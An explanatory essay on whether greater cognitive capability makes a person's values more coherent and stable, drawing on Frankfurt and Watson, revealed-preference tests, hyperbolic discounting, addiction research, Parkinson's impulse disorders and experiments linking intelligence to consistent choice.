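# Does greater cognitive capability make a person's values more coherent and stable?

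## What would it mean for a person's values to become more coherent and stable?

People want things that conflict, and they often act on desires they would rather not have. Philosophers since Plato have discussed this as weakness of will and free agency. In the twentieth century, economists asked whether a person's choices could all come from one consistent ranking, and psychologists have measured how people differ in intelligence and self-control. This work all bears on whether greater cognitive capability makes a person's values fit together better and last longer, or only makes the person better at getting what they happen to want.

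A person's values are coherent to the degree that their preferences fit together, and stable to the degree that those preferences stay the same across repeated choices, moods and years. Suppose a man has lost more than he can afford betting on football. On Monday he is calm and sincerely resolves to stop, for reasons he can list, but on Friday night he bets fifty pounds. His preferences may be incoherent, like those of someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. They may instead be consistent on each day but change between Monday and Friday, which would make them unstable. Or he may think on Friday exactly what he thought on Monday and bet anyway, in which case his preferences haven't changed but he isn't acting on the ones he endorses.

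These failures can occur separately. Someone who has preferred A to B, B to C and C to A for thirty years has stable but incoherent preferences. A convert who lives as consistently after the conversion as before it has coherent values throughout, but not stable ones. A gambler who bets every night and despises himself every morning may choose with complete regularity without ever acting on what he endorses.

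### Desires about desires

To say that the man endorses one of his desires and disowns another, we need an account of endorsement. The best-known one comes from the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", reprinted in Gary Watson's anthology *Free Will* (1982). Frankfurt defines a first-order desire as a desire to do something, such as place a bet. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, such as wanting not to want to bet. A person's will is the first-order desire that moves them to act, and a second-order volition is wanting a particular desire to be one's will. Frankfurt distinguished second-order volitions from other second-order desires because people can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. His example is a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving to understand them better,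 but has no wish to take the drug.

Frankfurt then compared addicts who share the same physical dependence. The unwilling addict wants the drug, also wants to abstain, and wants the desire to abstain to be the one he acts on. When he takes the drug, he can meaningfully say that he took it against his will. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to renew it if it faded. The wanton addict may have the same conflicting desires as the unwilling one, but he has no preference about which one he acts on. Frankfurt used "wanton" for any creature with no second-order volitions, including animals, very young children and perhaps some adults. He thought that ordinary adults also act wantonly some of the time.

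Frankfurt allowed that a wanton in this sense may have "rational faculties of a high order" and may deliberate carefully about how to get the drug, without ever considering whether he wants to be moved by his desire for it. Frankfurt also held that a creature without reason could not form second-order volitions, since it takes reason to become critically aware of one's own will. So on his account, reasoning power is necessary but not sufficient for caring which desires move one.

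Watson (1975) made the standard objection in *Free Agency*, which is that a second-order volition is itself only a desire. If the gambler wants to bet, wants to stop, and wants to act on the desire to stop, then he has three desires, and nothing so far gives the third any authority over the other two. He could be a wanton about his second-order desires, and the same is possible at every higher level. Frankfurt had anticipated this regress and replied that a person can end it by identifying decisively with one desire, a commitment that "resounds" through all the higher orders. Watson found this arbitrary, because deciding to ask no more questions does not explain why that desire is more the person's own than its rivals.

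According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt later revised his answer to appeal to a person's "satisfaction" with their motives, meaning an absence of restlessness or resistance towards them. This stops the regress. But a gambler who has resigned himself to his urge to gamble would presumably count as satisfied, and it is not obvious that resignation amounts to endorsement.

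Watson's alternative was to start from what a person values. To value something is to think it good or worth pursuing, and a person can desire things without valuing them to any degree. He gives the case of a squash player who is losing badly and feels an urge to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. The player does not assign a small value to the injury and then find that other considerations outweigh it; he assigns it no value whatever. More often the person sees something in what they desire, and the desire is simply stronger than their estimate of its worth. The gambler is probably of this second sort, since even on Monday he would admit that betting is exciting. Watson called the considerations that produce a person's all-things-considered judgements their valuational system, and those that move them to act their motivational system. People are free agents to the extent that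 the two coincide. (He also thought that a compulsive desire is one that operates more or less independently of the valuational system, though rival theories of compulsion exist.)

It is hard to tell what people value, because their desires can affect what they say about it. Watson defined a person's values as the principles and ends they would set out "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment" as belonging to a good and defensible life. He noticed that some desires distort a person's judgement for as long as they last. A gambler may sincerely say on Friday night that a bet is a fine idea. Hunger is different, because someone who has just eaten still agrees that eating is worthwhile for the hungry. To tell which kind of desire the gambler has, we can ask him on Monday whether a bet on Friday would be worth placing, given that he will want to place it. If he says yes, the desire is like hunger,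 but if he says no and regrets the bet on Saturday, the desire temporarily distorted his judgement.

On this approach, a person's considered values are what they think is worth pursuing after reflection and would stand by when calm and informed. An impulse is a desire that moves them now, whether or not they endorse it on reflection. Requiring the person to be informed goes a little beyond Watson. Some philosophers go much further and ask what a person would want with full knowledge and flawless reasoning.

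Even a calm person's attitudes may not reflect what they value, though. Watson observed that a person's upbringing can leave them averse to divorce even when they no longer believe their marriage is worth keeping, and that such an aversion is as independent of judgement as an appetite. The gambler's Monday resolution could likewise be left over from a strict upbringing, something he would not defend if he thought about it. Watson also conceded in his introduction to the 1982 anthology that indoctrination poses a problem for both Frankfurt's account and his own. A calm person can state with conviction values that someone else instilled. Even so, valuing seems a better starting point than second-order volitions, which Frankfurt granted a person may form capriciously and without serious thought. When people hope that somebody will come to live by their values, they hardly have in mind a capricious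 wish about desires.

### A test for coherence

Economists can test coherence from a record of what a person bought and at what prices, without asking what the person endorses. Suppose the gambler divides his spending money between bets and everything else. In the first week, a bet costs 1 and a unit of anything else costs 2. He buys 2 bets and 4 units of other things, the bundle (2,4), for 10, passing up the bundle (4,2), which would have cost 8. In the second week, the prices swap, so a bet costs 2 and a unit of anything else costs 1. He then buys (4,2) for 10, when (2,4) would have cost 8.

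The two purchases cannot both come from one ranking of bundles, provided he always has some use for a little more of something, because each week he showed a preference for the bundle he turned down in the other. The general test for such conflicts is the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. Buying one bundle when another cost no more reveals a preference for the first, and these preferences can form chains, from A to B to C. Choices satisfy GARP if, whenever a chain leads from A to B, the person never buys B at prices where A is strictly cheaper. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of choices satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function, a numerical ranking of bundles in which more is better, could have produced all of them.

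Almost no one with a long enough record passes perfectly, so economists also measure how severe the conflict is. Afriat's efficiency index is the largest fraction *e* of every budget that can be used in these comparisons without leaving a contradiction. At *e* = 0.9, the gambler's first purchase counts as evidence only against bundles that cost 9 or less. The bundle (4,2) costs 8, so the conflict remains. At *e* = 0.8, the limit is 8 and each comparison becomes a tie, which is not a contradiction because a person may be indifferent between two bundles. His index is therefore 0.8, where 1 would be full consistency.

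The same figure falls out of the algebra. Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, restate Afriat's result as the existence of a utility number φ and a positive number λ, roughly the worth of an extra unit of money, for each purchase. For these two purchases the conditions are

φ₂ ≤ φ₁ + λ₁(8 − 10*e*) and φ₁ ≤ φ₂ + λ₂(8 − 10*e*).

Adding them gives 0 ≤ (λ₁ + λ₂)(8 − 10*e*), and since both λs are positive, this holds only if *e* is at most 0.8.

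Polisson and Quah think an index of 0.8 can be read as wasted money if the claim is worded carefully. Whatever consistent utility function one credits the person with, there is at least one purchase where they could have done as well for about 20% less, and for some such function the possible saving is never materially more than that. Much applied work treats 0.8 as meaning just that the person wastes 20% of their money. Echenique (2021), in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that waste presupposes some goal the person could have reached more cheaply, while an index below 1 means that no utility function fits the choices. He constructs a pair of purchases with an index of 0.8 in which swapping the two bundles between the two sets of prices would have saved 35%. He accepts an earlier version of the careful wording as the closest link between the index and wasted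 income, and objects mostly to people who drop the qualifications.

His other criticism matters more here because it concerns stability. Echenique imagines shoppers who each have two selves, Jekyll and Hyde, with fixed but very different tastes. Alice shops as Hyde in nine periods out of ten, and Bob switches every period. Most people would call Alice's preferences far more stable, yet at the prices Echenique chose, both get a coherence score of exactly 0.8. In another example, with four goods, the score rises over part of the range as the two selves' tastes move further apart. A coherence score is therefore a poor guide to how often or how far a person's preferences shift.

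The test can even miss a reversal entirely. Suppose both goods cost 1 in both weeks, and the gambler spends 10 on (2,8) one week and 10 on (8,2) the next. He passes, because choosing different bundles at the same price is compatible with being indifferent between them. *A caveat for the application of the critical cost efficiency index* (Murphy and Banerjee, 2025) shows that the index can also miss inconsistencies, because under certain conditions it equals 1 even though the choices violate the axioms.

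Passing GARP also doesn't show whether a person would defend the ranking behind their choices. *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2013), which used the test in a large experiment, describes a participant who must split points between two accounts, only one of which will pay out, each with equal probability. Someone who puts everything into the same account every time scores a perfect 1, even though this often means choosing the more expensive account for no better chance of a payout. Similarly, a gambler who spends all his spare money on bets every week, whatever they cost, passes GARP because always giving in to that impulse leads to the same choices as having the single aim of placing as many bets as possible.

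Failing the test is also ambiguous because it can have several causes. Choi and colleagues list mistakes in carrying out a choice, rules of thumb that people use because working out the best option is too much trouble, and unrecorded factors, such as time or a changing reference point, that alter what the person wants. Only the last looks much like the gambler's problem.

### What "capability" covers

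Cognitive capability is the power to learn, reason, remember and plan, whether on one's own or with outside help. Its parts need not have the same effect on the gambler. With more knowledge, he would be aware of the bookmaker's margin. With more reasoning power, he could work out what fifty pounds a week comes to over ten years, or build a cleverer betting system. With more foresight, he could predict on Monday how he will feel on Friday and ask his bank to block the payment, but he could also move some money where his wife will not see it. Executive control, the capacity to hold a goal in mind and stop a ready response, is related to intelligence but distinct from it. He needs it when his thumb is over the button. Outside help might come from a friend who takes his phone away, or from a tipster who suggests bets.

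Which of these uses the man makes of his abilities depends on what reason can do, and Watson contrasted Humean and Platonic views of this. On the Humean view, reason works out what is true and how likely each outcome is, then calculates how to satisfy desires it had no part in choosing. The man would use it for Friday's desire as readily as for Monday's. On the Platonic view, reason also judges what is worth having, and that judgement is itself a motive, so better reasoning could change what he wants as well as how he gets it. Watson accepted at least this much of Plato's view, but he did not think that such judgements always override other motives.

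Greater capability might lead a person to act more on their considered values, because someone who understands more and can restrain themselves is better able to notice a bad desire and refuse it. It might instead strengthen whichever desire is dominant, because the same abilities can be used to pursue any goal.

The two expectations differ over whether the gambler's conduct on Friday would come closer to his judgement on Monday. A rise in measured coherence would not show which expectation is right, because his choices might well pass GARP more easily if he simply became a more disciplined bettor, with fewer slips and a fixed plan for his stakes.

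## In what ways can desire be fragmented or compulsive?

A gambler who resolves on Monday to stop may still bet on Friday for different reasons. The bet may seem better once it is close, he may have a craving that has little to do with how good he thinks betting is, or he may be in a pub where his reasons for stopping never come to mind. Greater cognitive capability would probably help more with some of these problems than with others.

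### Preferences that reverse as a reward gets closer

People usually value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it, which psychologists call delay discounting. The American psychiatrist George Ainslie has argued for decades that people and other animals discount along a hyperbola. A reward of size *A* that is *D* days away then has a present value of

V = A/(1 + kD),

where *k* is higher for people who discount more steeply. Suppose *k* is 1 per day and someone can have either 50 on day 10 or 100 on day 15. On day 0, the 50 is worth 50/11, or about 4.5, and the 100 is worth 100/16, or 6.25, so they plan to wait for the 100. By day 10, the 50 is available immediately and worth 50, but the 100 is still five days away and worth only 100/6, or about 16.7. They take the 50. Their preference flipped on day 6, although the rewards and dates never changed.

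Lowering *k* to 0.1 removes this reversal, but raising the smaller reward to 70 brings one back:

| *k* per day | Choice | Values on day 0 | Values on day 10 | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 or 100 | 4.5 and 6.25 | 50 and 16.7 | plans to wait, then takes the 50 |
| 0.1 | 50 or 100 | 25 and 40 | 50 and 66.7 | plans to wait and waits |
| 0.1 | 70 or 100 | 35 and 40 | 70 and 66.7 | plans to wait, then takes the 70 |
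| 1 | 70 or 100 | 6.4 and 6.25 | 70 and 16.7 | plans to take the 70 and takes it |

With these dates, someone with *k* = 1 reverses when the smaller reward is between about 17 and 69, and someone with *k* = 0.1 reverses when it is between about 67 and 80. The range narrows from 52 to 13, and it would disappear only if *k* were 0, meaning no discounting. In the last row of the table, however, the person with *k* = 1 wants the 70 from the start and feels no conflict, while the more patient person plans to wait for the 100 but then takes the 70.

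Economists have traditionally assumed exponential discounting, in which each extra day of waiting cuts a reward's value by the same proportion. *Individual Differences in Intertemporal Choice* (Keidel, Rramani and colleagues, 2021) gives the discount factor as 1/(1 + r)^D, where *r* is the discount rate and *D* is the delay. Suppose someone must choose between a reward of 50 and a reward of 100 that comes five days later. If *r* is 0.1 per day, the extra wait reduces the value of the 100 to 62.1, so they prefer it whenever we ask. If *r* is 0.2, the value falls to 40.2, so they always prefer the 50. Someone with the higher rate is very impatient, but their preferences are stable.

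How steeply someone discounts is a fairly stable trait. Keidel and colleagues report correlations of 0.5 to 0.8 between tests up to a year apart. They also report twin studies that attribute about half of the variation between people to genes. But this stability doesn't prevent reversals, because someone whose *k* never changes will still plan to wait and then give in at the same point every time. Discounting also becomes less steep from childhood to early adulthood, and people with higher intelligence scores tend to discount less.

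### Bargaining with one's later self

Ainslie thinks of a person who discounts hyperbolically as a succession of selves with partly conflicting interests. A review of his book *Breakdown of Will* gives the example of the writer John Cheever, who made plans in the morning and frustrated them by drinking in the afternoon. Cheever would keep to the morning's plan only if he still had some reason to do so when he would rather drink.

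Ainslie thinks this reason can come from predicting one's own behaviour. If Cheever drinks today, he has evidence that he will drink on similar days, so today's choice affects how much he can expect from all of them. Ainslie (2016) writes in *Intertemporal Bargaining in Habit* that people learn to interpret their current choices as test cases.

The formula shows why this might work. On day 10, the person with *k* = 0.1 prefers 70 now to 100 in five days, because the delayed 100 is worth only 66.7 to them. Suppose they expect to face the same choice again ten days later and to choose the same way then. Taking the smaller amount both times is now worth 70 + 35 = 105, and waiting both times is worth 66.7 + 40 = 106.7, so they prefer to wait. At *k* = 1, this hardly helps. If a person chooses between 50 now and 100 in five days, and the choice recurs every ten days, they would prefer to wait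 only if they believed that about 1,500 later choices, spanning more than forty years, depended on this one.

Greater capability should help people manage preference reversals. People who discount future rewards less steeply have fewer reversals and can overcome them by linking fewer choices together. Someone who remembers past lapses and can imagine a long series of future ones also has more reason to treat today's choice as a precedent. But the larger, later reward may be something the person doesn't value on reflection, as when a gambler successfully bargains with himself to skip Friday's bet and save for a weekend at a casino.

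The reversals have better support than Ainslie's explanation that people overcome them by bargaining in this way. In *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, he argues that such bargaining needs neither a separate faculty of will nor brain centres with incompatible goals. He accepts that it makes a unique preference impossible to predict from a person's prior incentives, which presumably makes the model harder to test. In *The Subjective Experience of Intertemporal Bargaining* (2012), he calls the hyperbolic curves well-established facts but admits that the hypothesis has gone "beyond both documented fact and common sense".

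### "Wanting" without liking

In the discounting model, the person who takes the 50 at least gets the reward they chose. The neuroscientists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge think that people can also pursue a reward much more intensely than their enjoyment of it justifies. Their theory, which they proposed in 1993 and defend in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024), separates "wanting" from liking. Liking is the pleasure of consuming a reward. "Wanting", which they put in quotation marks, is a motivational pull that cues such as the sight of a drug can trigger, sometimes without the person's awareness.

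Berridge and his colleagues came to this distinction through experiments on rats. Many scientists in the 1980s believed that the neurotransmitter dopamine produced pleasure, so the researchers expected rats without it to stop enjoying sugar. Rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant brain regions never ate or pursued any reward voluntarily, but they licked their lips as usual when the researchers put a sweet solution into their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats work harder for food, but they didn't appear to like it more.

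In Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction, repeated, intermittent drug use makes this system more reactive in some vulnerable people. They call this sensitization and think it can last for years after the person stops using the drug. It increases "wanting" but not liking. As evidence, they cite a ten-year study of drinkers in which those who developed an alcohol disorder reported wanting alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.

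In one study, cocaine users chose between two buttons, one for a salt solution and the other for a dose of cocaine too low to feel. They said that both buttons were worthless and often insisted that they were pressing them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. Researchers have also got rats to seek out a rod that gave them electric shocks, by stimulating the amygdala whenever the rats encountered it. The rats kept returning to touch the rod and climbed over a barrier to reach it. This shows that a rat under artificial stimulation can pursue something that gives it no pleasure, although Robinson and Berridge think that this happens in humans only in a few extreme cases, if at all.

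Other researchers, including George Koob, think that people with addictions take drugs mainly to escape withdrawal and other distress. Robinson and Berridge agree that this often contributes, but they point out that many people relapse long after withdrawal has ended. Their review defends their own theory, so the rival explanation is still worth considering. Both explanations could be right about different people, or about the same person at different times.

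If the theory is right, a more knowledgeable gambler could predict when he will crave a bet and avoid the cues. He could also learn not to treat the craving as a sign that he would enjoy betting. But there is no obvious reason why either would weaken the craving, because it doesn't depend on what he believes about the bet. Intelligence may even help him satisfy it. Robinson and Berridge argue that addiction isn't just habit, because people with addictions often show considerable ingenuity in raising money, finding a supplier and negotiating a purchase.

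### New compulsions in Parkinson's patients

Drugs for Parkinson's disease provide some of the clearest evidence that a desire can change without a general loss of intelligence. The disease destroys neurons that produce dopamine, and doctors often treat it with dopamine agonists, which stimulate dopamine receptors directly. Some patients who take them develop impulse-control disorders, such as binge eating or compulsive gambling, shopping or sexual behaviour.

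Estimates of how many Parkinson's patients develop impulse control disorders vary a lot. *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* (Scanferla and Djamshidian, 2026) cites studies that put the proportion at 15%, 28% and up to 40%, and one in which 46% of patients developed a disorder within five years. Robinson and Berridge put it at up to 45% for patients on agonists. The studies use different screening methods, and patients sometimes hide the behaviour out of shame.

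Comparisons within a single study are more informative. Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, found signs of a disorder in 15.4% of 253 Parkinson's patients who took agonists and 6.9% of 217 who didn't. A Spanish study, *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders*, found these disorders in 12.7% of 613 patients and 1.6% of 179 people without Parkinson's, and the risk rose with the dose of agonist. Neither study assigned the drugs at random, but Scanferla and Djamshidian also report that newly diagnosed patients who have taken no medication have no more of these problems than healthy people, and that symptoms often improve when patients switch from agonists to slow-release levodopa, another Parkinson's drug. The drugs therefore probably contribute, although most patients who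 take them never develop a disorder.

*Impulse Control Disorder in Parkinson's Disease* (Martini, Dal Lago and colleagues, 2018) combined 25 studies of medicated Parkinson's patients, 625 with an impulse control disorder and 938 without. Patients with a disorder scored 0.21 standard deviations lower on reasoning tests, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.56 lower to 0.14 higher, which is compatible with either no difference or a moderate deficit. They were clearly worse at switching between tasks, by 0.49 standard deviations, and also made worse decisions about rewards, though that result was less robust. The studies compared different patients at one time, so they can't show whether these weaknesses came before or after the disorder.

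A general decline in mental ability seems an unlikely explanation, though. *Medications, Deep Brain Stimulation, and Other Factors Influencing Impulse Control Disorders* reports that patients with dementia have lower rates of these disorders, even though some studies have linked the disorders to low scores on short cognitive tests. The patients also don't simply lack the ability to stop an action. Scanferla and Djamshidian report that those with active disorders often halt a movement they have started faster than other patients and healthy people do.

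It is harder to say whether the patients' considered values change. Many don't think their behaviour is a problem, while others complain that they have lost control. Scanferla and Djamshidian describe one patient who adopted cats while taking increasing doses of an agonist and then felt an uncontrollable urge to kill them, which distressed and confused him. He resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict. A patient who sees nothing wrong with his new gambling may be closer to the willing addict, or may just be failing to notice the harm it is doing him.

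### Compulsion or choice?

Researchers disagree about whether drug use in addiction is compulsive. The psychologist Gene Heyman argued in *Addiction: A Disorder of Choice* (2009) that it is voluntary. He pointed to large American surveys in which most people who had once been dependent on illegal drugs had stopped by their thirties, usually without treatment and often for ordinary reasons such as money or family. He thinks people with addictions choose what seems best each time without considering the combined effect of their choices. The philosopher Hanna Pickard argued in "Psychopathology and the Ability to Do Otherwise" (2015) that most people with addictions can still abstain, even if they find it very hard. She also stresses that drugs relieve suffering, so someone with few other sources of relief may have a good reason to keep taking them.

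People with addictions respond to incentives. In a 1994 trial, the psychologist Stephen Higgins and colleagues gave 40 people with cocaine dependence the same counselling, and half of them could also earn vouchers for goods by providing cocaine-free urine samples. In the voucher group, 75% completed the 24 weeks of treatment, compared with 40% of the others. They also stayed off cocaine for an average of 11.7 weeks in a row, compared with 6.0. If their cravings had been literally irresistible, the vouchers could not have had this effect.

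Robinson and Berridge agree that addiction is nothing like Aristotle's example of compulsion, a wind that carries a person off without any contribution from them. They propose that it instead involves "motivational compulsion", which distorts a person's choices but can still respond to rewards and punishments. They compare an addicted person to a starving one, who may turn down food several times but will find it hard to do so every time. Someone with a 99% chance of resisting each urge, independently of the others, has a 37% chance of resisting a hundred in a row. If the chance of resisting each urge rises to 99.9%, the chance of resisting all hundred rises to 90%. A small improvement in self-control could therefore change a person's behaviour a lot, even if the urges stayed just as strong.

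In "Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice" (2013), Berridge and the philosopher Richard Holton argued that addictive desires are unusually strong and, unlike ordinary desires, don't weaken when someone learns that what they want isn't worth having. People can still resist these desires, but it takes effort.

It seems most plausible that a desire can respond to incentives and still be compulsive, in the sense that its pull is largely insensitive to the person's judgement of what it is worth. Responding to incentives is different from responding to one's own judgement. A voucher for abstaining gives a person something else to want straight away, but a gambler's belief that betting is ruining him gives him nothing comparable to want on Friday night.

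Robinson and Berridge have more trouble explaining the people who stop by themselves. They suggest that many of these people were never strongly sensitized, but they could say this about anyone who stops unless someone can measure sensitization beforehand. Such a measure may be possible, since they cite studies in which stronger brain responses to drug cues were associated with a greater risk of relapse.

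The dispute also affects what we should expect from greater capability. If Heyman is right, a person who can keep the long-run harms in mind should often choose differently. If Pickard is right, better reasoning may change little while the person's alternatives remain poor, though it might help them find better ones. And if a craving doesn't respond to judgement, better judgement will help mainly by giving the person ways to avoid or outlast the craving.

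### Desires that never meet

In Ainslie's model, a person compares all their options on a single scale, even if the weights change with time. Some philosophers doubt that a mind is always unified enough for this. In "Paradoxes of Irrationality" (1982), the American philosopher Donald Davidson described a man who trips on a branch in a park and throws it into a hedge so that nobody else will trip. On the tram home, he worries that the branch may be sticking out, and he goes back to return it to the path, even though he thinks that, all things considered, he should stay on the tram. The worry gives him a reason to go back. It also causes him to ignore his principle that he should do what he judges best overall, without giving him a reason to ignore it. Davidson concluded that the mind has partly independent divisions, so that a desire in one can affect another without giving it a reason, much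 as one person can influence another.

The American philosopher David Lewis gave a simpler example about belief in "Logic for Equivocators" (1982). He had believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These can't all be true, but he used different beliefs in different situations and corrected them only when he considered all three together. Lewis was an exceptionally able logician, which suggests that reasoning power alone doesn't remove this kind of inconsistency. The person also has to bring the conflicting beliefs to mind at the same time.

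Most philosophical work on fragmentation concerns belief, but desires could be fragmented in the same way. When the gambler sits at home with his bills, he wants to be out of debt, and when he watches football in the pub, he wants to win a bet. If each situation brings up only one of these desires, he never weighs them against each other. In the discounting model, by contrast, he compares the two on Friday and chooses to bet.

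"Shard theory" is an attempt to explain how such desires develop. The AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set it out in "The shard theory of human values" (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong. They suggest that when an action leads to a reward, the brain strengthens the processes that produced the action, which makes them more likely to influence behaviour in similar situations. They call the influences that build up this way "shards", and think a person's values consist of them. In one of their examples, a baby learns to grab juice when it is in front of him. As he learns more about the world, the same shard can lead him to look for juice that he can't see.

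The theory is speculative and depends on disputed assumptions about how much of human motivation is learned. Research on addiction does support the narrower claim that situations can switch desires on and off. Robinson and Berridge mention that flight attendants who smoke typically don't crave cigarettes during a long flight until it is nearly over. However, this evidence is about cravings and may not extend to motives like loyalty or ambition.

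If shard theory is right, what the child learns in the juice example makes him better at getting juice but doesn't make him consider whether he should have it. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) define intelligence for their purposes as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, in many different environments. An agent could likewise become more intelligent in this sense without revising its goals. They warn, though, that their definition has little to do with IQ, so it would be a mistake to assume that clever people work this way.

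Better memory and a wider span of attention should still help with fragmentation by making it easier to consider two desires together. This may show the gambler that he can't both clear his debts and bet every Friday, but it doesn't tell him which to give up, whereas Lewis could settle his conflict by finding out which way the street ran. Muehlhauser and Helm quote the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's warning that people's goals "themselves are ambiguous", so the difficulty isn't only in expressing them clearly. If Minsky is right, the gambler may have no settled preference between the two until he makes up his mind.

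## Are more intelligent people more consistent in what they prefer?

If better memory and reasoning help people notice conflicts between their preferences, more intelligent people should make more consistent choices. Most studies find that they do, but the differences are small, and it is unclear how much they reflect people's values.

### Consistency in experiments

Choi and colleagues recruited 1,182 adults from a representative panel of the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each participant made 25 choices online, dividing points between two accounts, only one of which would pay out. The relative price of points in the two accounts changed between choices, so the researchers could test the choices against GARP. The average efficiency index was 0.881 out of 1.

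Participants with less education scored 2.6 percentage points lower than those with more. The standard deviation of the scores was 14 points, so the two groups overlapped heavily. The gap between older and younger participants was about twice as large, at 5.1 points.

Education is only a rough guide to intelligence. But Drichoutis and Nayga (2018) note in *Economic rationality under cognitive load* that consistency in the Dutch sample also rose with scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three questions with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

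The Dutch panel also recorded people's finances. In the published version of the study, Choi and colleagues (2014) reported that households had 15 to 19% more wealth when the person who managed their money scored one standard deviation higher on consistency. The main estimate came from 517 households and compared those with similar incomes, education and family structures. It hardly changed when the researchers also accounted for income from earlier years. This suggests that the score reflects something that matters outside the experiment, although a third trait, such as carefulness, could help people both to choose consistently and to look after their savings. The result also doesn't show that the wealthier households were living by their considered values.

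Willadsen, Zaccagni and colleagues (2024), in *Measures of cognitive ability and choice inconsistency*, used a different test with 686 Danish children and 2,332 Danish adults. The children made a series of choices between a reward today and an equal or larger reward in four weeks. A child who would wait for one reward should also wait for any larger one, so they should switch from the immediate reward to the delayed one at most once. The researchers counted children who switched back and forth as inconsistent. They tested choices about risk in the same way, using lists of gambles.

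The participants also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, or a children's version of it, and a test modelled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which people work out the missing piece of a pattern. The last two columns show how much lower the rate of inconsistency was for people who scored one standard deviation higher on each test:

| Group and type of choice | Inconsistent | Difference per SD, pattern test | Difference per SD, reflection test |
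|---|---|---|---|
| Children, rewards over time | 20.0% | 5.9 points | 6.0 points |
| Children, risk | 23.6% | 6.9 points | 5.0 points |
| Adults, risk | 14.6% | 4.6 points | 5.6 points |

These differences are large compared with the overall rates, but the tests are poor at predicting who will be inconsistent. Among adults, age and sex accounted for 2.8% of the variation, and adding both tests raised this to only 5.8%.

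Inconsistent choices can also give a false impression of what people prefer. The economist Ola Andersson and colleagues had studied whether intelligent people are more willing to take risks in the same Danish adults. Someone who chooses partly at random will look cautious on one list of gambles and bold on another, depending on where in the list a risk-neutral person would switch from one gamble to the other. People with lower test scores made more random choices, so the researchers could reverse the apparent link between intelligence and risk-taking by changing the list.

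### Learning to be consistent

In *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) tested whether people make the same choices when asked again. They showed 308 people in Britain and Germany the same 15 sets of lotteries five times. The participants got no feedback and could put off a choice at a small expected cost.

By the last round, a single strict ranking could explain the choices of 57.5% of participants, nearly twice as many as in the first round. Only about a quarter were consistent across all 75 choices, even allowing for ties. About half of this group seem to have been indifferent between at least two lotteries, which would explain why they sometimes switched. Early mistakes and the greater number of choices must account for part of the drop from 57.5%, but it also shows that people who were coherent in one round weren't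 always stable across all five.

Participants with greater cognitive ability were more consistent, especially those who did well at verbal reasoning and at a task with sequences of letters and numbers. Among people who started out inconsistent, those who became consistent by the end had greater cognitive ability than those who didn't.

Nobody told the participants how their choices had turned out, so they can't have learnt which lotteries paid best. More able people may have been quicker to work out what they wanted. Or they may just have been quicker to find a rule, such as always taking the lottery with the highest worst prize, that saved them from thinking through each choice.

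### Are inconsistent choices mistakes?

Someone whose choices conflict because they clicked in the wrong place may still have coherent values. Willadsen and colleagues found that the adults who switched back and forth were more likely to misunderstand how to earn the most money in a separate game. This suggests that some of them were confused or not paying attention.

The economists Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck tested this more directly in 2022. They asked people whether they wanted their choices to follow certain rules of rational choice, then showed them where they had broken rules they had accepted. *Rationality and Cooperation* (Moghaddasi Kelishomi, Sgroi and Sofianos, 2026) reports that participants resolved 47% of the conflicts by changing their choices to fit the rule and 13% by giving up the rule. So people often seem to regard their inconsistencies as mistakes, though some participants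 may have changed their answers because they thought the experimenters wanted them to.

Moghaddasi Kelishomi and colleagues used 25 choices like those in the Dutch study, but scored them with a stricter consistency test that also penalised putting more points in the more expensive account. Scores on this test correlated only mildly with scores on Raven's matrices. They then grouped participants by consistency and had them play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do well if both cooperate but each can gain in the short run by defecting.

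In a short game, more consistent people cooperated more and earned more, mainly because they made fewer errors in carrying out their strategies. For example, a consistent person who planned to cooperate as long as the other player did was less likely to defect by accident. Intelligence also increased cooperation, but by helping people respond better to what the other player had done. If this is right, consistency is partly an ability to follow through on a plan. This isn't evidence of self-control, though, because sticking to a strategy in a short game is much easier than resisting a craving.

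### Making people reason under pressure

If people make consistent choices by comparing the options carefully each time, distracting them should make them less consistent. Drichoutis and Nayga tested this with 178 students in Athens. Before each task, half had to memorise an eight-digit number and the other half a single digit. The longer number clearly interfered with thinking, since the students who memorised it got 39% of multiplication problems right, compared with 56% in the other group. Yet their average consistency score over 60 budget choices was 0.939, slightly higher than the other group's 0.927.

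The researchers planned their sample to detect a difference of more than 5 points, about twice the Dutch education gap. But after adjusting for the students' characteristics, the group with the longer number scored 1.5 points higher, with a standard error of 1.5, so a true fall of more than about 1.5 points is unlikely. However, the students could take as long as they liked over each choice, and might have been less consistent if they'd had to hurry.

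An earlier experiment by Marco Castillo and colleagues tested morning people and evening people at the wrong time of day for them, and this also left their GARP scores unchanged.

Intelligence still predicted consistency among the Athens students. Each extra correct answer on a nine-question version of Raven's matrices went with a consistency score about 1 point higher. Put in standard deviations, students who scored one higher on the test were very roughly a sixth more consistent, a difference similar to the Dutch education gap. People who reason better seem to be slightly more consistent, but they don't seem to need all of their reasoning power for each choice.

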